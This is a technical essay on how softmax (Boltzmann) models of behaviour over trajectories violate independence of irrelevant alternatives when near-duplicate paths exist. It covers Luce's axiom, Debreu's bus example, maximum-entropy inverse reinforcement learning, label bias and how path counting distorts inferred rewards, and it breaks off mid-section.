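# Near-duplicate trajectories and independence of irrelevant alternatives in softmax models of behaviour

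## What does a softmax over trajectories assume about the options?

A softmax model of behaviour predicts what a person or machine will do when it pursues a goal imperfectly. It turns scores for the available options into probabilities. Options with higher scores get higher probabilities, and no option gets zero. Roboticists use such models to predict where people will move and to infer what they want from their movements. Economists use closely related models to forecast which product or means of transport people will choose. In robotics, the options are often trajectories, which are courses of action from start to finish.

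Many of the trajectories open to an agent differ only trivially. Someone walking round a table can pass it on the left or on the right, and each side has room for many slightly different paths. A softmax gives each path its own share of probability, so the side with room for more paths gets more probability, even if no path is better than any other. This follows from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same when other options are added or removed. Every softmax has this property, but people's choices often violate it when some of the options resemble one another, so a softmax mispredicts those choices.

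### The model

The usual framework for decisions in stages is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action and moves to a next state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. A trajectory, written ξ, is the whole sequence of states and actions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple six-by-six grid whose squares are grass, rock, water or plain ground. The states are the squares, the actions are single moves (or staying put), and the goal lies in the corner opposite the start.

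Features are the measurable properties of a trajectory that might matter to the agent, here the number of squares of each terrain along the way. The reward of a trajectory is typically a weighted sum of its features:

R(ξ; w) = w · Φ(ξ)

Φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's feature totals and w lists the weights. One simulated walker in the experiment has a high weight on grass and the other has a high weight on rock. In this framework, the weights fully specify each walker's preferences.

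The trajectory-level softmax then gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β R(ξ; w)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β R(ξ′; w))

The sum runs over every available trajectory ξ′, and the normaliser Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly reward affects the probabilities. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on those with the highest reward. A trajectory with one unit more reward than another is 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and about 148 times as likely at β = 5. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Shah and colleagues, like many others, omit β and absorb it into the size of the weights. For trajectories that form a continuum, such as the motions of a robot arm, an integral replaces the sum and the formula gives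 a probability density.

Researchers also call this the Boltzmann model, after the distribution of the same form in physics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe Boltzmann rationality as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment. The Stanford robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), teaches the trajectory softmax as a way to learn rewards from demonstrations, and adds that the formula needs an extra factor for the probability of each transition when the environment is random. The Boltzmann assumption is also used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train language models on people's comparisons between outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making.

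### Inferring a reward from a trajectory

With known weights, the formula predicts behaviour. An observer who has seen the behaviour can also run it backwards and ask which weights would explain it. This is reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning. The observer starts with a prior belief b(w) over candidate weights, sees a trajectory ξ, and applies Bayes' rule:

b′(w) = b(w) P(ξ | w) / Σ b(w′) P(ξ | w′)

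Suppose a walker can take a route over grass or one over rock, and the observer starts with equal priors on two hypotheses. Under the first, the grass route is worth 1 and the rock route 0. Under the second, the values are swapped. The walker takes the grass. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is e/(e + 1), or 0.73, under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. The observer now believes with probability 0.73 that the walker likes grass. Shah and colleagues and the Stanford textbook both use a variant without a prior, choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

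The normaliser in P(ξ | w) depends on w, so a candidate w gains support when it makes the observed trajectory rewarding compared with everything else the agent could have done. The modeller has to decide which alternatives to include, and the inference depends on that decision.

### Luce's axiom

IIA follows from the formula in one line. Divide the probability of one trajectory by that of another, and the normaliser cancels:

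P(ξ₁ | w) / P(ξ₂ | w) = exp(β [R(ξ₁; w) − R(ξ₂; w)])

No third trajectory appears on the right-hand side. Adding options increases Z, which lowers the probability of every existing option by the same factor.

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this property his starting point in 1959. His choice axiom states that the odds of picking one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If every option has some chance of selection, it follows that each option o has a positive number v(o), its desirability, and that

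P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′)

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), a paper on robots that learn from people, explains that the softmax is the special case of the axiom in which desirability is the exponential of reward.

Luce suggested in 1977 that the axiom's greatest strength was perhaps as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) proves that the axiom amounts to two simpler conditions combined. The first is a classical consistency condition on choice without randomness: roughly, that someone who picks an option from a long menu should also pick it from a shorter menu that still includes it. The second is a consistency condition on probabilities. This result supports the axiom as a standard of rational choice, but it doesn't show whether people meet that standard.

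### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu, reviewing Luce's book in 1960, gave an example in which he thought people's choices would not follow Luce's axiom. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) quotes it. A listener choosing between a recording of the Debussy quartet and one of Beethoven's eighth symphony picks Debussy with probability 3/5. The probability is the same when the Beethoven is a second recording under another conductor, and the listener is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings. The three desirabilities must then be in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, so when all three recordings are on offer, Luce's axiom gives Debussy a probability of 3/7. A listener who preferred Debussy to either Beethoven recording would now choose Beethoven more often than Debussy, only because a second Beethoven recording is available. Intuitively, Debussy should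 stay at 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings should split the rest, and Kruis and colleagues report that comparable experiments have since supported this.

A version of the example with buses is famous, although *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) notes that Debreu himself used only the recordings. A commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The operator adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. IIA keeps the train and the red bus at equal odds, and the blue bus matches the red one, so each of the three gets 1/3. The train loses a third of its trips from this commuter just because a bus was added in a different colour. If the commuter does not care about colour, the sensible prediction is 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus. The odds of train against red bus then rise from 1 : 1 to 2 : 1, which IIA forbids. Actual commuters may fall somewhere between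 the two predictions, and *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proposes a choice model with a parameter that moves the train's share from Luce's 1/3 up to 1/2.

Economists who estimate such models call this the duplicates problem. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) point out that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser. A passenger who picks vehicles by colour treats a red bus and a blue bus as different options, no matter how similar they are mechanically. Duplicates therefore have to be identified from people's choices rather than by inspecting the buses.

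Options can also be partial duplicates. Gul and colleagues imagine a traveller who is indifferent between two destinations and does not care which airline to fly. One large airline serves both destinations, and two small ones serve one destination each. If the large airline competes with only one small airline, it gets 3/4 of the trips. These are all the trips to the destination that only it serves and half of the trips to the other. If all three airlines compete, the large one gets 1/2. Luce's rule, fitted to the large airline's share against each small one, would predict 3/5. Trajectories often overlap in this way, since two routes may share most of their length and then split.

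Adding a similar option can also raise an option's probability. Kruis and colleagues discuss an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, who offered one group of people a choice between six dollars and a nice pen. In that group, 36% chose the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% took it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%. This also violates IIA, but in the opposite direction from the bus example, because adding a similar option increased the share of the one it resembled. A correction that only makes similar options share their probability cannot produce this increase. Debreu's case is therefore one of several ways in which people depart from IIA, but it matters most for trajectories, because near-duplicate trajectories are usually about equally good.

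### One path on the left, three on the right

Bobu and colleagues apply the objection to movement. A person can reach a goal by two equally good paths, one on the left and one on the right. The softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. If there are two more paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path and just as good, each of the four paths gets 0.25, so the predicted probability of going left falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With n equally good paths on the right, the probability of going left is 1/(n + 1).

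The left-hand path is exactly as good as before. Raising β does not change the probability of going left, because the rewards are equal and β cancels out. Even an agent modelled as perfectly rational therefore goes left only one time in four.

A modeller who foresees the problem with buses can list "bus" only once. Trajectories are harder to group this way because, as Bobu and colleagues stress, they form a continuum. Two paths can be similar to any degree, and there is no obvious point at which they become the same option. Some trajectories also have many more neighbours than others. A motion that brings a robot arm near its joint limits, or through a tight gap between two obstacles, has few, while a motion through open space has many. We should therefore expect lopsided cases like the one above in a real space of trajectories.

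A softmax over trajectories needs a base measure, which sets the weight options carry before reward is taken into account. On a finite list, the base measure gives each path one unit of weight. In a continuum, it is usually volume in the modeller's chosen coordinates, so changing the coordinates can change the predictions even if the rewards stay the same.

The softmax satisfies IIA in the left/right case: the left path and the original right path have equal probabilities before and after the addition, as IIA requires. The assumption that fails is that the walker satisfies IIA over this particular list, in which three entries are a single option to the walker. A softmax over the shorter list "left, right" would give 0.5 again and would also satisfy IIA. IIA is always relative to a list of options, and neither the softmax formula nor the axiom specifies the list.

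### Why the model remains in use

Part of the answer is that the softmax is easy to compute. On the six-by-six grid, with five actions and twenty steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences, but a program can compute Z without listing them. The reward of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, so its exponential is a product, and Z can be built up one time step at a time. Shah and colleagues report that the computation their method needs is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps, which here is 3,600. Fitting the weights is also simple, because they are adjusted in the direction of the difference between the feature totals in the demonstrations and those that the current weights predict. A model in which each trajectory's weight depends on its resemblance to all the others generally can't be computed step by step like this.

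The other part is theoretical, since several independent arguments lead to the same formula. It is the least committed distribution that reproduces certain averages in observed behaviour, and it also describes an agent that must spend effort to work out which option is best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list both among its justifications. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), the computer scientist Silviu Pitis adds a derivation for agents that act over many steps. It applies the ordinary axioms of expected utility to the lottery by which the environment produces the next state, and two further axioms to the agent's own selection among actions. Each of these two axioms covers both the agent's probabilities and the values it attaches to states.

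The first of these is IIA. For probabilities, it requires the ratio between two actions' probabilities to depend only on the difference between their values. For values, it requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared from the menu. The second axiom is monotonicity: a better action gets a higher probability, and improving an action never lowers the value of the state. Pitis proves that an agent with at least three actions, in a finite environment where future rewards count for less than present ones, satisfies all these axioms if and only if there is some β > 0 for which

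π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action, γ is the discount factor, and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. The first line is a softmax over actions, and the other two make up the soft Bellman equation. Ordinary planning sets the value of a state to the value of its best action. The soft Bellman equation replaces that maximum with a log-sum-exp over all the actions, which gives the soft value. The soft value exceeds the average value of the actions the agent takes by an amount that grows as its choices become more random. Pitis interprets this surplus as the value of being able to choose.

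The result requires three actions because with only two, there is a single ratio to explain, and many rules fit the axiom. The odds could be exp(d³), for example, where d is the difference in value. With three actions, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. If each action is one unit better than the next, the cubic rule gives e × e = e² for the product but e⁸ for the direct odds of a over c. Only an exponential of d itself satisfies this condition for every pair of differences. The half of the proof that deals with values also needs a third action. Pairwise comparisons, the usual data of RLHF, therefore do not by themselves force the softmax form.

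This supports the softmax as a model of people less than the word "rationality" in the title might suggest. Luce wanted to describe human choice, whereas Pitis uses the axioms to prescribe how an agent should choose, and grants that the value half of IIA is a strong assumption on which much of the proof depends. Pitis also says that IIA should not be applied when actions are similar or correlated, which is Debreu's case. The paper suggests testing whether the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities changes when other actions are added or removed. If it does, the softmax is the wrong model for that set of options.

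The theorem also covers only single actions. It assumes IIA separately in each state, but a softmax over trajectories also requires that the relative probability of two whole trajectories not depend on which other trajectories exist. Pitis calls this dynamic IIA and leaves open whether IIA in each state implies it.

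## Where in a sequence of decisions do extra paths gain weight?

A trajectory-level softmax treats behaviour as one choice from a huge list of paths. A real walker or driver makes many small choices in turn, as the soft Bellman equation describes. The two descriptions give identical predictions when each action has only one possible result and the agent does not discount the future. In the step-by-step version, extra paths gain weight at each state that offers a choice, through the log-sum-exp in that state's soft value.

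### The soft value as a count of paths

With certain results and no discounting, one can solve the soft Bellman equation backwards from the goal, where V = 0. Suppose that a state s offers n actions and that each leads to the same total reward q. Its soft value is then

V(s) = (1/β) log(n exp(βq)) = q + (log n)/β

If n actions each have value q, an ordinary planner values the state at q, however large n is. The soft value is q + (log n)/β. At β = 1, the added term is 0.69 for two equally good actions and 6.9 for a thousand. At β = 5, it is 0.14 and 1.4. Pitis notes that the soft value always lies between the value of the best action and that value plus (log n)/β, so no set of n actions can add more than n equally good ones do.

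The additions accumulate from fork to fork. Ten two-way forks in a row, with equally good branches everywhere, add 10 × (log 2)/β = (log 1024)/β, and 1,024 is the number of paths through them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which brought the trajectory-level softmax into reward inference, does the same calculation without the logarithm. Each state has weight exp(βV). An action's weight is its exponentiated reward times the weight of the state it leads to, and a state's weight is the sum of its actions' weights. The agent takes each action with probability equal to its share of that sum. If all rewards are zero, a state's weight is the number of paths from there to the goal.

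Numbers can also make up for quality. Compare one best path, with reward R, to n paths that each fall short of it by Δ. The inferior paths together outweigh the best one when n exp(β(R − Δ)) exceeds exp(βR), that is, when

n > exp(βΔ)

The threshold is about 20 for βΔ = 3 and about 22,000 for βΔ = 10. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so a detour can exceed even the larger threshold. A detour with fifteen two-way forks contains 32,768 paths. If each of them falls short by βΔ = 10, the model still predicts that the agent will probably take the detour.

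Loops make this worse. Suppose a driver at a junction can leave for the destination at no cost, or first drive round one of three blocks and return to the same junction, at a cost of 1.2 per block. With β = 1, there are 3^k paths with k loops, each with weight exp(−1.2k). The direct path has weight 1 and the weights of all paths sum to about 10.4, so the driver leaves directly with a probability of less than 10%, although every loop only adds cost. If a block costs only 1, the sum is infinite and the model gives no probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the normaliser can diverge even if every state on the road has a negative reward.

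The same arithmetic affects artificial agents that use soft values to plan. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) shows that the number of available actions can strongly change what such agents learn, but does not affect ordinary reinforcement learning. A modeller can compensate by adjusting β, but only if every state offers the same number of actions. A junction with eight exits gets a bonus of (log 8)/β and one with two exits gets (log 2)/β, and no single β makes these equal. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (Knies, Lorca and Melo, 2020) describes travellers in the corresponding model of road traffic as "choice-loving", because adding a road, even a bad one, always raises the value of a junction to them.

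### Why the maximum-entropy argument gives each path one share

Ziebart and colleagues wanted to learn what drivers care about from the routes they take. Abbeel and Ng had already shown that an imitator earns as much reward as the driver if its average feature totals, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, match the driver's. But many distributions over paths satisfy that condition, and some favour particular paths for no reason that the features could explain. Ziebart and colleagues treated all paths alike to avoid such preferences.

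The principle of maximum entropy picks one distribution from this set: the one with the highest entropy, H = −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ). To find it, introduce a multiplier for each constraint, w for the feature averages and λ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to P(ξ) to zero:

−log P(ξ) − 1 + w · Φ(ξ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ξ) gives a probability proportional to exp(w · Φ(ξ)). This is the trajectory-level softmax with β absorbed into the multipliers w, which act as reward weights. Two paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a main advantage of the model, since it adds no preference beyond what the feature averages require.

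Whether the argument is neutral depends on the list of paths, because the entropy is a sum over that list. For the walker at the table, maximising entropy over paths leaves the choice of path as uncertain as possible but favours the right side by 3 : 1. Maximising entropy over sides instead makes the two sides equally likely.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the model in a way that exposes this choice. They look for the distribution that matches the feature averages while staying as close as possible to a reference distribution q, where closeness means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

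P(ξ) = q(ξ) exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Here q is the base measure. In the original model, with deterministic transitions, it equals one for every path. Snoswell and colleagues note that a modeller could in principle choose another q to express a prior preference among paths.

### Three paths from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate their model with a small network in which three paths with equal reward lead from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share their first part and then split, while path 3 is separate throughout.

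The trajectory-level softmax gives each path probability 1/3. In terms of the weights above, one path continues from A along the separate road and two continue along the shared road, so the driver takes the shared road with probability 2/3 and then takes each branch at the fork with probability 1/2.

Other researchers, including Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, had used an action-level softmax for reward inference. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. The formula at each junction has the same form as before, but Q* uses an ordinary maximum for all later decisions, so the fork adds nothing to the value of the shared road. At A the two roads are equally good, so each gets probability 1/2. The fork then splits the shared road's 1/2 equally between paths 1 and 2, giving each 1/4.

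Ziebart and colleagues consider this result a defect and call it label bias. The term comes from research on models that label the items in a sequence, such as the words in a sentence. In such a model, probability divides separately at each step, so at each junction a path competes only with the other options there, not directly with paths that branched off earlier. Paths through areas with many junctions lose probability at each one.

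The bias can be large. On the six-by-six grid, a walker who goes from one corner to the opposite corner, always moving towards the goal, can take 252 paths. If every square has the same reward, all these paths are equally good. The action-level softmax splits evenly wherever both directions are open. A path along two edges involves five such choices and has probability 1/32. A staircase through the middle involves nine and has probability 1/512, a sixteenth as much. The trajectory-level softmax gives each path probability 1/252.

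The best path can even be less probable than an inferior one. If paths 1 and 2 in the network are worth 1.2 each and path 3 is worth 1, then at β = 1 the action-level softmax gives 0.27 to each of the better paths and 0.45 to path 3. This is a problem for reward inference, because an observer who sees more drivers on path 3 than on either other path would naturally conclude that they prefer it. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, still give label bias as a reason to prefer the trajectory-level model.

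Someone who regards paths 1 and 2 as near-duplicates, like the red and blue buses, and path 3 as the train will instead find it sensible to predict 1/2 for path 3 and 1/4 for each of the others. Knies and colleagues discuss a network of the same shape, and they call 1/3 for each path unrealistic and the other assignment "more sensible". The disagreement is about what the driver chooses between. If the options are complete routes, the action-level softmax is biased against the two that share a road. But the trajectory-level softmax counts one direction twice if the driver first decides between two directions and hardly cares what happens later.

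The action-level softmax does not measure similarity, however, as two variations on the network show. Knies and colleagues let the shared road contribute 1 − θ to the utility of a path and each branch contribute θ, with θ between 0 and 1. When θ is close to 0, paths 1 and 2 differ only in a trivial last stretch, and a probability of 1/2 for path 3 seems right. When θ is close to 1, the three routes have almost nothing in common, and 1/3 for each seems right. Whatever the value of θ, the trajectory-level softmax gives path 3 a probability of 1/3 and the action-level softmax gives it 1/2.

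The other variation is the trip back from B to A, for which Ziebart and colleagues remark that the action-level softmax gives a different distribution. If the three paths reach B by separate roads, a driver starting there chooses among three roads, and each gets 1/3. Paths 1 and 2 overlap as much as before, but now at the end of the trip. The action-level softmax groups paths that begin alike, whether or not they are alike overall. It also fails for the walker at the table if the three right-hand paths diverge at the first step, since each then counts as a separate action and the left gets 1/4 again. A correction for near-duplicates has to measure how much the paths overlap, as route-choice models in transport research do.

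### What the taxi data can decide

Ziebart and colleagues also compared the two models on real routes. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles, and matched the traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments. After removing trips that were very short, noisy or full of cycles, they trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Given the start and end of each trip, the models predicted the route from 22 features describing the types of road and turn.

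| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Action-level softmax | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under the action-level model's weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Trajectory-level softmax | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The trajectory-level softmax did best on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap in log probability means the trajectory-level model gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-level model did, as a geometric average.

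These results support the trajectory-level softmax as a practical tool, but they provide little evidence about near-duplicates. The first two measures compare the driver's route with the model's single most probable route. Under a trajectory-level softmax, that is always the route with the highest reward, no matter how many similar routes surround it. A model could therefore divide probability badly among overlapping routes without lowering its score on these measures. The number of similar routes could affect the score only indirectly, through the weights the model learned. The table allows a rough check of where the advantage came from. The two models differ by 1.49 percentage points in distance matched. The gap shrinks by 0.44 points when the action-level model picks the highest-reward route under its own weights, and the remaining 1.05 points reflect a difference in the learned weights.

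Log probability depends on how a model divides probability among routes, but other differences between the two models also affect this comparison. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the trajectory-level model within a smaller class of "reasonably good paths", partly to save time and partly to limit cycles. This restriction removes many alternatives from the normaliser, including many near-duplicates. If it also applied when they computed the log probabilities, it would have raised them. The action-level model had no such restriction. Fitting the action-level model can also get stuck in a local optimum, whereas the trajectory-level model has a single best solution on a deterministic network.

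The fitting procedure can greatly affect how well a model predicts routes. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published 2008 algorithm computes the expected feature totals only approximately. In their test on 5,808 taxi trips in Porto, an exact version of the trajectory-level softmax predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest one, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule. A test of how overlap affects predictions would need to keep the fitting method and the set of routes fixed, vary only how the model treats similar routes, and use pairs of origins and destinations where some routes overlap heavily and others don't.

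### From IIA at each step to IIA over trajectories

Pitis leaves open whether an agent that satisfies IIA in each state also satisfies it over trajectories. The three-path network also helps with this question. The answer depends on discounting and chance.

Start with deterministic transitions and no discounting. The soft Bellman equation gives the log probability of a single action as

log π(a | s) = β [R(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)]

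The log probability of a trajectory is the sum of these terms over its steps. The soft value of each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so the sum telescopes:

log p(τ) = β [R(τ) − V(s₀)]

Here τ is the trajectory, s₀ is its starting state, and the final state has a value of zero. This expression is the trajectory-level softmax, with Z = exp(βV(s₀)). Other paths affect only V(s₀), which cancels in the ratio between two trajectories, so IIA at each step carries over to whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer prove the corresponding lemma in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Pitis's main theorem assumes discounting, but the soft Bellman equation also works without it if every trajectory ends after a limited number of steps.

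The result relies on both the value half and the probability half of Pitis's axiom. The action-level softmax satisfies the probability half in every state, since the odds between two actions depend only on their values. But the odds between two paths can still change when a third is removed. If road works close path 2, the probability of path 1 rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and that of path 3 stays at 1/2, so the odds between them change from 1:2 to 1:1. This happens because an action's value is the maximum over its continuations, which stays the same when one of two equally good continuations is removed.

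With a discount factor γ below 1, the arriving term shrinks to γV(s′) and the cancellation is incomplete:

log p(τ) = β [R(τ) − V(s₀) − (1 − γ) Σ V(s_t)]

R(τ) is the undiscounted total reward, and the sum runs over the states between the start and the end. The soft values depend on the other paths that leave those states. Adding a new continuation at one of them raises that state's soft value, which lowers the probability of every existing trajectory through it relative to trajectories that go elsewhere. The agent satisfies IIA at each step but violates it over trajectories, so the general answer to Pitis's question is no.

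If the fork in the network has n equally good branches and comes one step after A, the branches multiply the weight of the shared road by n^γ, compared with n without discounting. With γ = 0.9 and a thousand branches, the factor is about 500. If the fork comes k steps after A, the exponent is γ^k, so after twenty steps a thousand branches multiply the weight by only 2.3. Discounting therefore reduces the influence of extra paths according to how far in the future they separate, regardless of how similar they are.

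For discounted rewards, Gleave and Toyer's lemma applies to what they call the discounted likelihood, in which the probability of the action at step t is raised to the power γ^t. The terms then telescope again, giving the softmax formula with discounted reward in the exponent. But the discounted likelihoods of all trajectories do not sum to one, so they are not the probabilities that the agent follows those trajectories.

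Random transitions break the link in another way. The soft Bellman equation uses the expected value of the next state, while the trajectory passes through one particular next state. The difference between these two values stays in the sum at every step, and it too depends on which other paths exist. Keeping the trajectory-level softmax and multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions avoids this. Ziebart and colleagues do so when they assume that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how this method fails when the effect is large. In their example, an agent can take a safe route to a reward of 1, or a shortcut that leads to the same reward half the time and to a loss of 100 otherwise. Without discounting and at β = 1, the formula gives 2/3 of the probability to the safe route, 1/3 to the shortcut that succeeds and almost none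 to the shortcut that fails. No agent could behave like this, because half of all shortcuts end in the loss. With expected values, the shortcut is worth −49.5, so the agent almost never takes it.

Having n equally good outcomes instead of one raises the value of a state by (log n)/β if the agent selects among them, but does not change it if the environment selects, because the environment's probabilities sum to one.

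### Choosing a different base measure

That difference suggests a remedy in which the agent's own options are weighted as if they were chance outcomes too. Each of the n actions in a state gets a weight of 1/n before reward is taken into account. The sum inside the logarithm becomes an average, so n equally good continuations are worth q again. On the three-path network, the base measure is then 1/2 for path 3 and 1/4 for each of the others, which are also the predicted probabilities when rewards are equal. Snoswell and colleagues note that this uniform policy and the original model coincide if all trajectories have the same length. The match also requires every state to offer the same number of actions. The remedy has the same weakness as the action-level softmax, since each path gets 1/3 on the way back from B.

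A base measure can also correct for multiple paths that lead to the same outcome. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) consider a program that builds molecules from fragments and should produce each molecule with a probability that depends only on its quality. In their example, the program can build three molecules, one in two different orders and the others in only one. If all three are equally good, a softmax over trajectories produces the molecule with two orders half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that, in general, the probability of an outcome is proportional to its exponentiated reward multiplied by the number of trajectories that lead to it.

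To correct this, Deleu and colleagues choose a backward probability for each step, which is the probability that the program came from a particular previous state, given the state it has reached. They multiply each trajectory's weight by the backward probabilities of its steps. The products of these probabilities sum to one over all the ways of building a given molecule, so the number of ways no longer affects the molecule's total weight. They prove that the program then produces molecules in the intended proportions. The method works because the designers know that trajectories ending in the same molecule should count as the same. The walker's four paths all end in the same place, whichever side of the table they pass, so the final state can't be used to identify which paths are near-duplicates.

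In continuous spaces, the choice of coordinates affects probabilities much as the list of paths does in discrete ones. Suppose an agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1, with the same reward for every choice. If the base measure is uniform in x, the probability that x is below 0.5 is 0.5. If the same choices are described by u = x² and the base measure is uniform in u, that probability drops to 0.25, because x is below 0.5 exactly when u is below 0.25.

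Ordinary movements raise the same problem. Suppose someone crosses a ten-metre room at a constant speed between one and two metres per second and is indifferent between all the speeds. A modeller who describes the crossing by its speed predicts that half of all crossings will be slower than 1.5 metres per second. A modeller who describes it by its duration, between five and ten seconds, predicts that two thirds will be. Neither description is more natural. Similarly, a robot arm's movement could be described by the angles of its joints or the position of its hand.

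Pitis therefore treats the base measure in continuous spaces as an additional input from the modeller, and notes that Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, uses volume in whatever coordinates describe the actions. Changing the base measure has the same effect on predictions as changing the reward. For example, switching the coordinate from x to x² multiplies the density at x by 2x, as would adding a bonus of (1/β) log(2x) to the reward. An observer who sees only the choices and uses the wrong coordinates will attribute that bonus to the agent's preferences.

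## How does counting paths distort the intent inferred from behaviour?

An observer who infers rewards has to attribute every choice to preference or chance. A softmax over trajectories predicts that most walkers will pass the table on the right, only because that side has more paths. An observer using this model therefore treats going left as stronger evidence of a preference than going right. A mild preference for the right can then look like a preference for the left, and more data do not correct the error.

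### One walk past the table

Take one path on the left, three on the right, and β = 1. The observer thinks two hypotheses equally likely. Under "prefers left", the left path has reward 1 and each right path has reward 0. Under "prefers right", each right path has reward 1 and the left path has reward 0. The trajectory-level softmax gives these probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Left path | Each right path |
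|---|---|---|
| Prefers left | e/(e + 3) = 0.475 | 1/(e + 3) = 0.175 |
| Prefers right | 1/(1 + 3e) = 0.109 | e/(1 + 3e) = 0.297 |

If the walker takes the left path, the probability of "prefers left" rises by Bayes' rule from 0.5 to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.109), or 0.81. If the walker takes one of the right paths instead, the probability of "prefers right" rises only to 0.297/(0.297 + 0.175), or 0.63. An observer who treats the three right paths as one option gets 0.73 in both cases.

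Grouping the right paths gives odds of e, or 2.72 to 1, in favour of whichever side the walker chose. Counting them separately gives 4.35 to 1 after the left path (2.72 multiplied by 1.60) and 1.70 to 1 after a right path (2.72 divided by 1.60). The factor of 1.60 is the ratio of the two normalisers, (1 + 3e)/(e + 3). It arises because "prefers right" spreads probability over three attractive paths, while "prefers left" concentrates it on one. Counting paths separately therefore gives odds 1.60 times more favourable to "prefers left" than grouping does, whichever side the walker chose.

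With n paths on the right, the factor is (1 + n exp(β))/(exp(β) + n), which is always below both n and exp(β). At β = 1, it approaches e as n grows. In that limit, the observer learns almost nothing from a walk on the right, while a walk on the left raises the probability of "prefers left" to 0.88.

Recording only the side the walker took does not help. The softmax gives "went right" a probability of 0.89 under "prefers right" and 0.52 under "prefers left", so the odds are still 1.70 to 1. The observer has to group the paths in the list of options before computing the normaliser.

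All this assumes that the walker chooses a side and doesn't much care about the exact path. If the walker regards the four paths as four different options, 0.81 and 0.63 are the correct posteriors and 0.73 is wrong.

### Many walks

Now suppose the observer watches a large population and can infer any strength of preference. Let d be the reward of going left minus the reward of going right. People who choose between two sides go left with odds of exp(βd). The trajectory-level softmax predicts odds of exp(βd)/n, because the n right paths share the other side's reward. To fit the observed frequencies, the observer has to infer

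d̂ = d + (log n)/β

With three right paths and β = 1, the added term is ln 3, about 1.10. Indifferent people go left half the time, and the observer infers that they prefer the left by 1.10. People who prefer the right by 1 go right on 73% of their walks, and the observer still infers that they prefer the left, by 0.10.

The fitted model then predicts the population perfectly at this table because the inferred preference and the extra paths cancel out, so testing it on further walks there would not reveal the error. But at a table with one path on each side, the model predicts that three quarters of the indifferent people will go left. A robot that maximises the inferred reward will always go left, even on behalf of people who would rather go right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes more generally that when the assumed decision model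 is wrong, the reward it implies is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

### Crowded and sparse regions

Real trajectories do not come in neat groups of one and three, but the same calculation works if the observer sorts them by their features. Let N(φ) be the number of trajectories with feature totals φ. The normaliser becomes

Z(w) = Σ N(φ) exp(β w · φ)

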